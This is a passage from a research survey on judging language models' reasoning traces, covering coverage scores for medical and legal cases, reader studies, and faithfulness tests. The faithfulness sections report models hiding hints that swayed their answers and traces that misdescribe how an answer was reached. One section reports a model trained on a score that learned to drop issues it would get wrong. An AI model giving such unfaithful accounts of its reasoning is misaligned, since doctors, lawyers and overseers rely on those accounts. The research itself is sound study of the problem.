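coverage = (1/N) × Σ (matched points in case i / reference points in case i)

where N is the number of cases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, call this "reasoning recall" and take the reference points from published case reports. One report concerns a patient who had received a new liver because of Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, and later developed psychosis. The doctors concluded that it was schizophrenia. They gave three reasons: there was no sign of copper building up again, the level of the transplant drug tacrolimus had not risen beforehand, and they found no other illness or drug use to explain it. Llama 3.1 8B gave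 one of these reasons and the wrong diagnosis, so its coverage was 1/3. After training on other case reports it gave all three and the right diagnosis.

That second trace had full coverage, but its reasoning was still unsound. It also ruled out liver rejection from missed medication because the patient's tacrolimus level was low, even though a low level is what one would expect in someone who had stopped taking the drug.

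On 897 test cases, DeepSeek R1 gave 64% of the doctors' reasons. That figure may be slightly high, because each model had ten attempts at a case and Wu and colleagues scored a successful attempt whenever one of them reached the right diagnosis. They could not score OpenAI's o3 because its full trace is hidden from users.

The formula does not penalise extra points. Wu and colleagues chose this because a case report may leave out valid reasons. However, this lets a model raise its coverage by listing as many points as possible. It can also get full marks for mentioning a point without resolving it.

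### Issue trees from Korean judgments

Lee and colleagues deal with that last problem in LEGIT (Legal Issue Trees), the dataset behind the insurance example. It contains 24,406 judgments by Korean district courts in civil and administrative cases. They left out cases where the judge has discretion over the result, such as the amount of damages, so each case has one correct order.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, turned each judgment into a statement of facts and a tree of issues. The top of each tree gives the claimant's request and the court's final order. The level below lists the issues on which the order depends, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion, and these can branch into further issues. In the insurance case, the family's claim depends on whether the death was an insured accident. That depends on the three conditions, and whether the death was external depends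 on the man's illness. Half of the cases have at least seven issues. Lee and colleagues kept 300 cases for testing, corrected those by hand, and used the rest for training.

A model makes a decomposition error when it fails to identify an issue, and a deduction error when it identifies the issue but decides it wrongly. Given the real insurance case, the small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 7.8B made a decomposition error by never listing the three conditions. OpenAI's o3 made a deduction error when it wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the man had choked to death. Trace A contains both errors, since it misses the illness and therefore decides "external" wrongly.

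The score has a maximum of 10 points. If there are N issues below the top of the tree, a trace earns:

- 5 points if the final order is correct
- 2/N points for each issue it covers
- 3/N points for each issue it covers and decides correctly.

If the four points of the constructed case are the issues, a trace earns 0.5 points for covering each issue and another 0.75 for deciding it correctly. Trace A covers three issues (1.5 points) and decides two of them, "sudden" and "fortuitous", correctly (1.5 points). Its order is wrong, so it scores 3. Trace B covers none of the issues but gets the order right, so it scores 5.

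| Trace | Words | Longest chain of inferences | Issues covered | LEGIT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful, misses the fainting | 60 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| B: "claims of this kind usually fail" | 11 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 5 |
| C: short expert answer | 24 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 7.5 |
| D: Trace A five times over | about 300 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 |

Trace B beats Trace A without any reasoning about the case because the order is worth as much as everything else together. A trace with the wrong order can therefore never outscore one with the right order. Lee and colleagues chose these weights because the task is to predict the order, which is reasonable for a forecasting test. The scores for the separate parts are a better guide to the reasoning. Without the points for the order, Trace A has 3 out of 5 and Trace B has none. Trace C gets only 2.5 because it leaves out two conditions it didn't need to discuss.

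Lee and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, which was rather more lenient than lawyers applying the same lists. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had the highest average, 5.71. Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.82 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B averaged 4.02. A model could average near 5.7 by usually predicting the order but explaining little, or by analysing the issues well but often getting the order wrong, so the total alone is a weaker measure of depth than its separate parts. For the four models that Lee and colleagues broke down by difficulty, all three parts generally fell as the number of issues in a case rose. Models also missed more of the issues further down the tree, where the particular facts of the case come in.

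Lee and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the scores. The first was retrieval, where a search program finds ten statutes or precedents and adds them to the question. This raised Gemma 3 4B's score by about 0.4, with gains in coverage, correct decisions on issues and correct orders. A keyword search helped even though it found only about 4% of the citations that the court had used. They suspect that seeing some relevant law is enough to prompt a model to use more legal reasoning. If so, part of the gain came from this cue rather than from the content of the law. Giving three different models all the correct citations raised their scores by between 0.6 and 1.3.

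The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. With the LEGIT score as the reward, Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to that of the 27B model. It got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues.

The scoring rule helps explain why. In a case with seven issues, mentioning an issue earns 2/7 of a point even if the model decides it wrongly, while a correct order earns 5 points. Leaving out an issue that the model would get wrong therefore raises its expected score if doing so makes a correct order more likely by more than about six percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that wrongly deciding a lower issue damaged the conclusion above it more than missing some of the lower issues did. The trained model had a better total, but a lawyer worried about omissions might prefer the untrained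 one.

The model rewarded only for the final order did worse, scoring 4.31, and even got fewer orders right than the one trained on the whole score. Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

### Standard steps in medicine and human rights law

Where a profession has a standard procedure, evaluators can use one list of steps for every case.

*Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divided the treatment of kidney patients into nine steps, from summarising the problem to planning for a sudden deterioration. Four kidney specialists marked four models from 2025 on nine cases, giving each step 0, 1 or 2. The reported averages, which apparently combine the four specialists' marks into a score out of 8, were 7.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.39 for o3, 7.13 for DeepSeek R1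 and 6.23 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The models did best at summarising the patient's problem and at revising the diagnosis after test results (7.50 each). They did worst at listing possible diagnoses (6.56) and planning treatment (6.58). In one case, they did not change their treatment plans enough after the patient developed a sudden infection. The pattern is believable because both of the weaker steps require a doctor to think of something that is not yet in the notes, but nine cases are very few and the specialists' marks agreed poorly. The study also does not support using length to measure depth. DeepSeek used the most tokens and came third, while Llama used the fewest and came last.

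In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether a state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The model worked under three prompts: a bare instruction, an expert's description of the four steps, and a procedure that the model first derived from the Court's guide. Three senior law students rated its analyses of 22 cases.

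Each step was scored separately for whether it was present and how comprehensive it was. The steps were present 96% to 100% of the time, even with the bare instruction. Comprehensiveness varied more, from 3.95 out of 5 with the bare instruction to 4.45 with the expert's description. The expert's description also produced the shortest analyses, at 963 tokens on average compared with 1,341. However, the prompts also gave the model different information, so these results don't isolate the effect of length on comprehensiveness.

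Raina and colleagues call the analyses structurally complete but "substantively shallow". That is a harsh description of analyses rated about 4 out of 5, but a Turkish case they discuss shows what they mean. A prison had withheld printouts and photocopies from a prisoner. The Court accepted this because checking large numbers of such papers for hidden messages would overburden the staff. GPT-5.4 completed the necessity step without identifying that practical problem, and two of its analyses scored 2 out of 5 on that step.

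The same case also shows that length has little to do with depth. The Court dealt with lawfulness in a couple of sentences because nobody disputed it. Given the expert's description, GPT-5.4 wrote a thorough analysis of lawfulness and ended with a vague suggestion that the interference was unlawful. Its input did not include the parties' arguments, so it could not have taken into account that lawfulness was undisputed, but a lawyer with the file would still have found most of the analysis useless.

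GPT-5.4 also cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the Court's 13. It found between 81% and 86% of the Court's paragraphs that were in its input, but this coverage is less impressive given how many other paragraphs it cited.

Comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with predicting the Court's decision (0.08), whereas Lee and colleagues found a strong link between their issue scores and correct orders. Both results are plausible, because a LEGIT issue score includes the conclusions from which the order more or less follows, while the students' ratings were nearly all high and so varied too little to correlate with anything. The Court also found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could match GPT-5.4's accuracy under two of the prompts by always predicting a violation.

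### Good arguments that are not on the list

Reference lists can penalise a valid line of reasoning that their writers did not foresee, as happens to Trace C. The marking schemes for Chinese legal cases can do the same.

Answer keys can omit enough reasonable answers to lower a model's score noticeably. Bajwa and colleagues marked 18 of Gemini 3 Pro's open-ended answers wrong, but judged 17 of them to be clinically reasonable answers that were missing from the key. Counting those 17 as correct would raise the model's accuracy from 88.9% to 99.4%. A list of reasons is even less likely to be complete than a key of final answers like this one. It can also include points that an answer shouldn't have to raise. In a sample of LEGIT's training cases, about 5% of the issues were arguments that a party had made without any support in the facts.

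Looser matching helps with differences of wording. Lee and colleagues told their lawyers to give credit for any legally equivalent argument. If a claimant says that a penalty is too harsh because the violation was minor and unintentional, a trace that mentions only the question of whether the penalty was excessive still covers the issue. The drawback is that the trace gets credit without giving the claimant's reasons. Lee and colleagues found no workable rule for citations. At least 25 Supreme Court decisions in the dataset support the same point about creditors' rights, and each judgment cites only one or two of them, so the team left citations out of the score.

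None of this helps Trace C, which leaves out two issues. The list would have to show which points are essential and which become unnecessary once another point has settled the case. In the insurance case, "external" and the illness are essential to the insurer's defence, while "sudden" and "fortuitous" matter only if the death was external. Trace C covers both essential points, and Traces A and D each cover one. An insurer's lawyer preparing for an appeal would still want all four points, in case the finding on illness was overturned. Whoever writes the list therefore also has to know what the reader will use the answer for.

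## Whether a reader can follow and use the reasoning

Even a sound trace is of little use to a reader who can't understand it. Interpretability here depends on the particular reader as well as the trace. The reader may be able to follow the trace, predict what the model would answer if the case changed, and catch a wrong answer.

A reader can have some of these abilities without the others. The dead man's family could easily follow Trace B ("Claims of this kind usually fail") and predict the model's behaviour from it, since a model that reasons this way would refuse nearly any such claim. But they could not tell whether the refusal was right. They could predict from Trace A that the model would refuse the claim if the man had died with nothing in his airway, but they would not catch the wrong answer unless they knew that the fainting mattered. The insurer's lawyer would probably catch it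 with the file open.

Predictions of this kind fail if the trace is unfaithful. A model that favours payment whenever the input mentions a meal would still favour it with nothing in the airway, even if Trace A led readers to expect otherwise. Perturbation tests are the way to detect such unfaithfulness.

### Layout and cross-references

The measures that are easiest to run don't involve a reader. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to divide their work into labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, sets out a plan, carries out the reasoning, gives the answer and rates its own confidence. One part of the training reward required every label to appear once and in the right order. Another gave a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appeared in the reasoning section.

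The models learned both habits. On average, more than 99.7% of their traces had the sections in order. On one set of competition maths problems, the smallest model referred back to the list of facts in 86% of its traces, up from 16%.

References like these can help a reader navigate the reasoning, but writing "the facts are irrelevant" would earn the same reward. A model judge, QwQ-32B, also checked whether the reasoning used only the facts on the list. For the smallest model on the same problems, 99% of traces passed before the reward stage and 99% passed after it. The model was already using only the listed facts, so the reward mainly taught it to mention the list.

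The same judge usually rated these traces as more readable than those from models trained without the labels. No people took part in the comparison, and a language model can process ten pages as easily as one, so its readability ratings need checking against people's. Trace A would also pass the layout checks if someone sorted it under the headings "facts" and "plan", even though it never mentions the fainting.

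### Readers' ratings

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate traces from 1 to 5. The questions were about which events in a passage overlapped in time. Each person saw one of four kinds of trace:

- the full traces of DeepSeek R1
- summaries of those traces, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words
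- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- traces that a program built from the relevant facts, so that they were certain to be correct.

The program's traces were the easiest to follow, with a rating of 4.84. The summaries were rated 4.54, the explanations 4.28 and the full R1 traces 3.46. People also found the R1 traces more mentally demanding than the summaries, rating them 4.65 and 2.87 respectively.

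Before collecting these ratings, Bhambri and colleagues had trained four small models on each kind of trace. The R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the least helpful. This result is about training material and doesn't show that a model has to write unreadably to answer well. But developers who choose traces for their effect on accuracy have no reason to expect those traces to be readable.

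In the questionnaire's two "faithfulness" items, readers rate whether the reasoning has major gaps and whether it fits the facts in the passage. These items concern completeness and groundedness rather than faithfulness. Like any reader's rating of faithfulness, the scores measure plausibility.

Such ratings can mislead. Participants rated the summaries higher than the full traces for having no major gaps (4.54 versus 3.33), even though the summaries were shortened versions of those traces. No participant saw both, so they couldn't tell what a summary had left out.

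*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four headings (predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness) for a model that chooses software tools and fills in their settings, such as the city for a weather report. Eight raters judged five tasks each. The traces of a small Llama model trained with the new method scored between 4.78 and 4.85 on all four, while no rival version scored above 3.30 on any. The training rewards traces that explain how the model chose each setting, so it is believable that people found them clearer. But five tasks per rater is very few, and the faithfulness score of 4.78 again measures plausibility.

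The team also gave the traces to a second model to test whether they helped it choose the right tool and settings. Its success rate rose by 5 percentage points on one benchmark but fell by 28 on another, where the rival versions' traces lowered it even more. Traces that impress human readers can apparently still be poor guidance for another model.

Neither study tested whether readers can predict how the model's answer will change when the case changes. Their "predictability" item covers whether a reader could anticipate the next steps of the reasoning. Researchers could test predictions of the answer by showing people Trace A, removing a fact from the case, asking them what the model will now answer, and then running the model to check their predictions.

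### A small model in the reader's place

Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure of usefulness that did not require paying people. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, they gave a much smaller student model explanations that Llama 2 70B had written for commonsense questions, and measured how much the student improved over its results without them. They also tested robustness by paraphrasing an explanation and checking whether Llama kept its answer.

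A model that ignores its own explanation will pass the robustness test perfectly, because rewording the explanation can't change its answer. Yeo and colleagues partly addressed this flaw by also inserting mistakes into the explanation, which should change the answer if the model relies on it.

The usefulness test assumes that what helps a small model also helps a person. Yeo and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing to a high correlation between such scores and human judgement. Bhambri and colleagues' result casts some doubt on it, since the traces that helped their models most were the ones people struggled with. The set-ups differ in that Yeo's student model is given an explanation with each question, while Bhambri's models are trained to write their own. But anyone who uses a student model as a stand-in for doctors or lawyers should recheck the correlation with members of that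 profession.

### Finding planted errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people could find errors, as well as asking which format they thought would help. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, general knowledge and logic problems. Each solution came in six formats, and some versions contained one planted error. Participants had to pick the faulty step or report that there was none. These are the results for four of the formats:

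| Format | Named as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The format participants liked most was one of the worst for locating errors. Another format, a series of smaller questions, got the most votes for making errors easy to locate. It did fairly well at that but also caused the most false alarms. Participants agreed only modestly on which step led most directly to the answer, whatever the format.

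The difference in false alarms, 7.7% versus 20.8%, may reflect only a few people's judgments, because each participant judged each format only once in this task and many of those traces contained errors. The evidence for a difference in locating errors is stronger. Participants also saw correct and faulty versions of the same solution, so they could compare the two, whereas a doctor normally sees only one. Every planted error was a miscalculation or a false premise, so participants never had to notice a missing fact, as a reader would to catch the error in Trace A.

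### Physicians looking for false logic

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with physicians in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. Two of the authors read 100 of GPT-4's rationales for its diagnoses and looked for false logic or medical inaccuracy. They did this without seeing the original question, the correct answer or whether GPT-4 had got it right, to imitate a doctor who reads the model's account of a case without examining the patient.

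The physicians found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. How useful this check is depends on how often the model is wrong. GPT-4 got 78% of the full set of questions right with this kind of prompt. At that rate, out of 100 answers, the physicians would flag about 14 of the 22 wrong ones and about 14 of the 78 right ones for false logic. A flagged answer would therefore be wrong about half the time, and an unflagged one about one time in nine. A doctor would have good reason to recheck a flagged answer but could not assume that an unflagged one was right.

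The physicians had not seen the question, so they could not notice an invented or missing symptom, only faults visible within the rationale. Trace A would probably have passed, and some of the 35% of wrong answers in which they found no fault presumably passed for the same reason. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that a logical and factually accurate rationale does not guarantee a correct answer.

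Newer models' traces contain fewer errors for a reader to find. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of clinical traces from 17 models. The rate was 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The most common errors included ending the search for diagnoses too soon and sticking to a first impression. The study used a different list of errors, so its rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But if a model's traces rarely contain visible errors, a reader can use those errors to spot only a few of its wrong answers.

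An error that a reader finds in the reasoning is also weaker evidence that the answer is wrong than it used to be. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how the steps in long traces depend on each other, and concludes that a faulty step seldom affects the final answer. The model often abandons the step or corrects it later. The result may be partly due to the test's multiple-choice science questions, where a model can make a mistake and still pick the right option. The same mistake might affect a free-text diagnosis more.

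The length of a response may be of limited use as a warning sign. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a clinical study of DeepSeek R1 in which responses under 5,000 characters were strongly associated with correct answers, while longer ones often contained uncertainty or excuses for a wrong conclusion. But as with other links between length and accuracy, hard cases may explain much of this, and a doctor usually knows already that a case is hard.

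### Professionals who see reasons with the answer

The most important practical test of reasons is whether they improve decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form.

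| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

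Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Radiologists who saw it resisted wrong diagnoses better than those who saw the list of five diagnoses, but only about as well as those who saw almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians to identify errors, but it did so noticeably only in comparison with the list.

Part of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps no longer had a significant advantage. However, that comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. The steps still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The benefit may well be real, but it is probably smaller than 12 points.

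The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When the step-by-step output gave the right diagnosis, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was not. They rated the three forms of output as about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the danger of the list.

Sources can have a similar effect to reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then answered again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

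The physicians also judged whether each source supported the system's answer. When a physician had been wrong and the system was right, apparent support raised the share who switched to the system's answer from 34.0% to 76.9%. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it.

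These numbers are small, and the support was not assigned at random. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have judged its sources more generously. Also, no group saw the answers without sources. Even so, the drop from 92% to 35% is large enough to worry about.

AuntMinnie's trade-press article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a related study that Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the weaker GPT-4o. When the rationales were better, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71, where 1 would mean no association). In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a tumour in a woman's chest wall as synovial sarcoma. Its persuasive rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five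 readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Reasons make professionals more willing to accept advice, which improves their average performance as long as the advice is usually right. Reasons are much less dependable for helping professionals notice when the advice is wrong. Noticing this requires something to compare the reasons with, such as the patient's records.

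*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though its readers were model judges, which had to spot errors in the work of an AI agent that used electronic health records. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help them tell faulty work from correct work, and it made them worse at detecting misreported clinical values. Adding the records helped a great deal, because the judges could then compare the reported values with the real ones. Doctors may behave differently, but a hospital might do better to show them the relevant lab result than more explanation.

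### Summaries and reasoning that is not text

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that ordinary users have no established way to inspect a model's full reasoning trace, because mainstream products often hide it.

A summary is easier to follow. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, frustration fell from 4.58 with the full R1 traces to 2.04 with the summaries. But a summary may also make errors harder to catch. Suppose a model considers the fainting at length and dismisses it for a bad reason. A 100-word summary might keep only the three conditions of the policy. The lawyer would then think the model had overlooked the fainting, and the family might not think of it at all. If the model wavered between paying and refusing, a summary that left this out could also make readers too confident that it would give the same answer after a small change in the facts. Bhambri and colleagues did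 not test either possibility.

Some models do part of their reasoning in a form other than ordinary text. DiffusionGemma, the Google model that drafts many tokens at once and then revises them, passes its current draft and a set of numerical vectors from one round of revision to the next. People cannot read the vectors directly. If one counts them as unreadable, the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time.

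*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes an attempt to make the vectors readable. The researchers kept only the information about the eight most probable tokens at each position in the draft. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, so it did not seem to need the rest. The most probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final wording at that position or nearby, though many of the less probable ones made no obvious sense. If these tokens count as readable, the ratio falls from 28.6 to 1.1. The model's output was also about as useful as Gemma 4's for monitoring its behaviour.

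Reading each draft still does not explain how the model got from one to the next. The researchers call being able to read the drafts variable transparency and being able to explain the changes between them algorithmic transparency, and they consider the second harder to achieve for this kind of model. Every token in the draft can change in each round, and later text can influence earlier text, so someone who reads the finished trace from top to bottom may be wrong about the order in which the model settled each part. In the insurance case, such a model could settle on "the insurer pays" in an early draft and fill in the three conditions above it afterwards. The finished text could be identical to Trace A, and only someone with access to the drafts would know the difference.

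## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Reading a trace can't show whether it produced the answer, so the evidence comes mainly from perturbation tests.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three descriptions of a reasoning trace that people often confuse. A trace is decorative if it played no part in producing the answer, and unfaithful if it misdescribes what did. Even a decorative trace may be useful to a reader checking the answer.

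Evidence that a trace is decorative is not evidence that it misleads anyone. The answer would probably be the same without Trace B ("Claims of this kind usually fail"), which would make the trace decorative, but it may still describe its model's method faithfully. If the model behind Trace A simply favours payment whenever the facts mention a meal, Trace A is both decorative and unfaithful, but a lawyer could still check its three conditions against the file.

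### Hidden cues and damaged traces

Most later tests follow one of two experiments from 2023, both described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the first, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. The traces never mentioned the pattern and instead contained reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

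In the second, Tamera Lanham and colleagues kept the question unchanged and altered the trace, for instance by cutting it short or deleting steps. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the missing text. They also found traces with a wrong intermediate step but a correct final answer, which the model had presumably reached some other way.

The first generation of reasoning models still often failed to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer into the prompt as a hint. When the hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

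Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this kind of test wrongly classes incomplete traces as unfaithful. Suppose the insurance file contains a note saying that the claims department expects to pay. The note might lead a model to read "external" generously and so recommend payment. A trace that gave this reading but omitted the note would be incomplete, but it would still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found such cases, where an unmentioned hint changed the answer through the trace. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. With more computation per question, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

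They are right that failing to mention a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, but the omission still matters to the reader. If the note from the claims department tipped the decision, the family's lawyer would want to know, however well the rest of the trace describes the model's reasoning. It makes little difference whether we call an omission like that unfaithful. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

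Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes see how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts added more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is correct, but the description leaves out much of how the model added.

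### An audit of medical traces

Xu and colleagues combined these approaches and applied them to medical questions. They tested 14 models. Eleven were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including four specialised for medicine and two trained to write long reasoning. The other three, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, were closed. All 14 are small or old by the standards of December 2026. The test used 200 multiple-choice questions from each of four medical benchmarks (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU).

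The procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers the original question, with a trace.
2. A program makes one of 30 kinds of edit. Thirteen kinds change the question and 17 change the trace.
3. After an edit to the question, the model starts afresh and sees only the new version.
4. After an edit to the trace, the model sees the original question and the damaged trace, without its stated answer, and continues from there.
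5. The researchers compare the new answer, and where possible the new trace, with the original.

This produced about 364,000 outputs, including some 54,000 from a side test on maths and general-knowledge questions.

Some edits to the question change its clinical meaning by dropping a sentence, changing the patient's age or sex, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". Other edits should not change it, such as adding that the patient's cousin recently travelled abroad.

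In one example, the question is which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B writes that acetazolamide does and correctly picks it. The program then changes "acute" to "chronic". In the new trace, the model writes that mountain sickness is also known as acute mountain sickness, discusses the acute form, and picks acetazolamide again.

### Traces that do not register the edit

The main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR). It is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the trace does not register the change and the answer stays the same:

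CDR = (edits with no change registered in the trace and no change of answer) / (all edits tested)

Xu and colleagues calculated it from 10,615 edits to age, sex, negation and severity, using the 11 open models. They could not include the closed models because they had stored only the answers for those models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
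| Trace did not register the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The rate was between 68% and 96% for nine of the models and 51% for the small distilled version of DeepSeek R1. Meditron 7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but only because more than half the time it changed its answer without registering the edit.

A simple rule decided whether a trace had mentioned an edit, mainly by looking for the new word. It made mistakes, especially with negation, where it counted any "does not" as a mention. One author checked 150 cases by hand and found that the rule caught nearly every real mention, but about half of the mentions it reported were false. The measurement still seems reasonably reliable, because a model judge that read for meaning agreed more closely with the author's labels and gave almost the same overall rate, 74.3%.

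The interpretation of the 72.9% rate is more doubtful, because it combines cases where the model ignores its trace with cases where it misreads the question and then follows its trace. In the mountain-sickness example, the trace describes the question as one about the acute form and names the drug for that form, and the model picks that drug. The trace agrees with the answer and may well have produced it. The model's mistake was in reading the question, but the example still counts towards the rate.

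### What clinicians thought of the edits

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions without knowing which model had answered them. For 98.5% of the questions, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. This figure includes questions they considered ambiguous. For 60.4%, both were confident that the correct answer was unaffected.

A model that kept its answer therefore usually did what a doctor would do. For example, doctors sometimes treat the chronic form of mountain sickness with acetazolamide too.

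The remaining issue is that the trace doesn't mention the edit. Probably more than half of the 10,615 edits changed only the patient's age or sex, because few questions contained a phrase that the program could negate (10%) or a severity word that it could reverse (14%). The age changes were large, with patients between 18 and 60 becoming 5, 12, 75 or 85. Even so, a concise surgeon might write the same two lines about a man with textbook appendicitis whether he was 40 or 75, without mentioning his age, and would then count as decoupled. Leaving out the edit is harder to excuse when it removed a fever from the notes, but the overall rate combines both kinds of edit.

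The edits also varied in quality. One clinician rated 54.8% of them fully valid and the other 36.5%, with most of the rest borderline. This is unsurprising because the edits were made by word substitution, which can give a five-year-old an adult's medical history.

The two clinicians also examined 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer. One judged 17.3% of the changes clinically harmful and the other 33.3%, and they agreed on 10 (13.3%). In one, a model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after a change of age or sex. These cases are a better reason for concern than the decoupling rate because the answer itself changed in a dangerous direction.

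### A score that cannot tell good from bad

Xu and colleagues also report a composite score:

composite = 0.5 × (share of answers that change after meaning-changing edits) + 0.5 × (1 − share that change after harmless edits)

A model that changes its answer after every meaning-changing edit and never after a harmless one scores 1. A model that never changes its answer scores 0.5 (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1), as does one that always changes it (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0).

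All 14 models averaged between 0.50 and 0.54, which Xu and colleagues describe as chance-like. But a perfect doctor would also score about 0.5, since the right answer almost never changed. The team recognises this problem, so they rely mainly on the decoupling rate. The same problem means little can be learned from one of their follow-up tests, in which they told two models to choose only an answer that followed from their written reasoning. The composite moved by no more than 0.005, but it might not have moved even if the instruction had worked perfectly.

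### Damaging the trace or leaving it out

The paper's case that the traces are decorative therefore depends more on its other two tests. In the first, the researchers damaged the trace by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, swapping two steps or inserting an irrelevant remark. Averaged over these edits, the median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy.

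Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The table below, taken from the paper's appendix, shows the share of answers that changed for six of the open models. The truncation column combines cuts that left 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace.

| Model | Accuracy, intact trace | Accuracy, damaged trace | Answers changed by truncation | Answers changed by an irrelevant remark |
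|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 53% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 54% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 50% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 66% | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 67% | 17% | 1% |
| Med42 8B | 66% | 66% | 23% | 5% |

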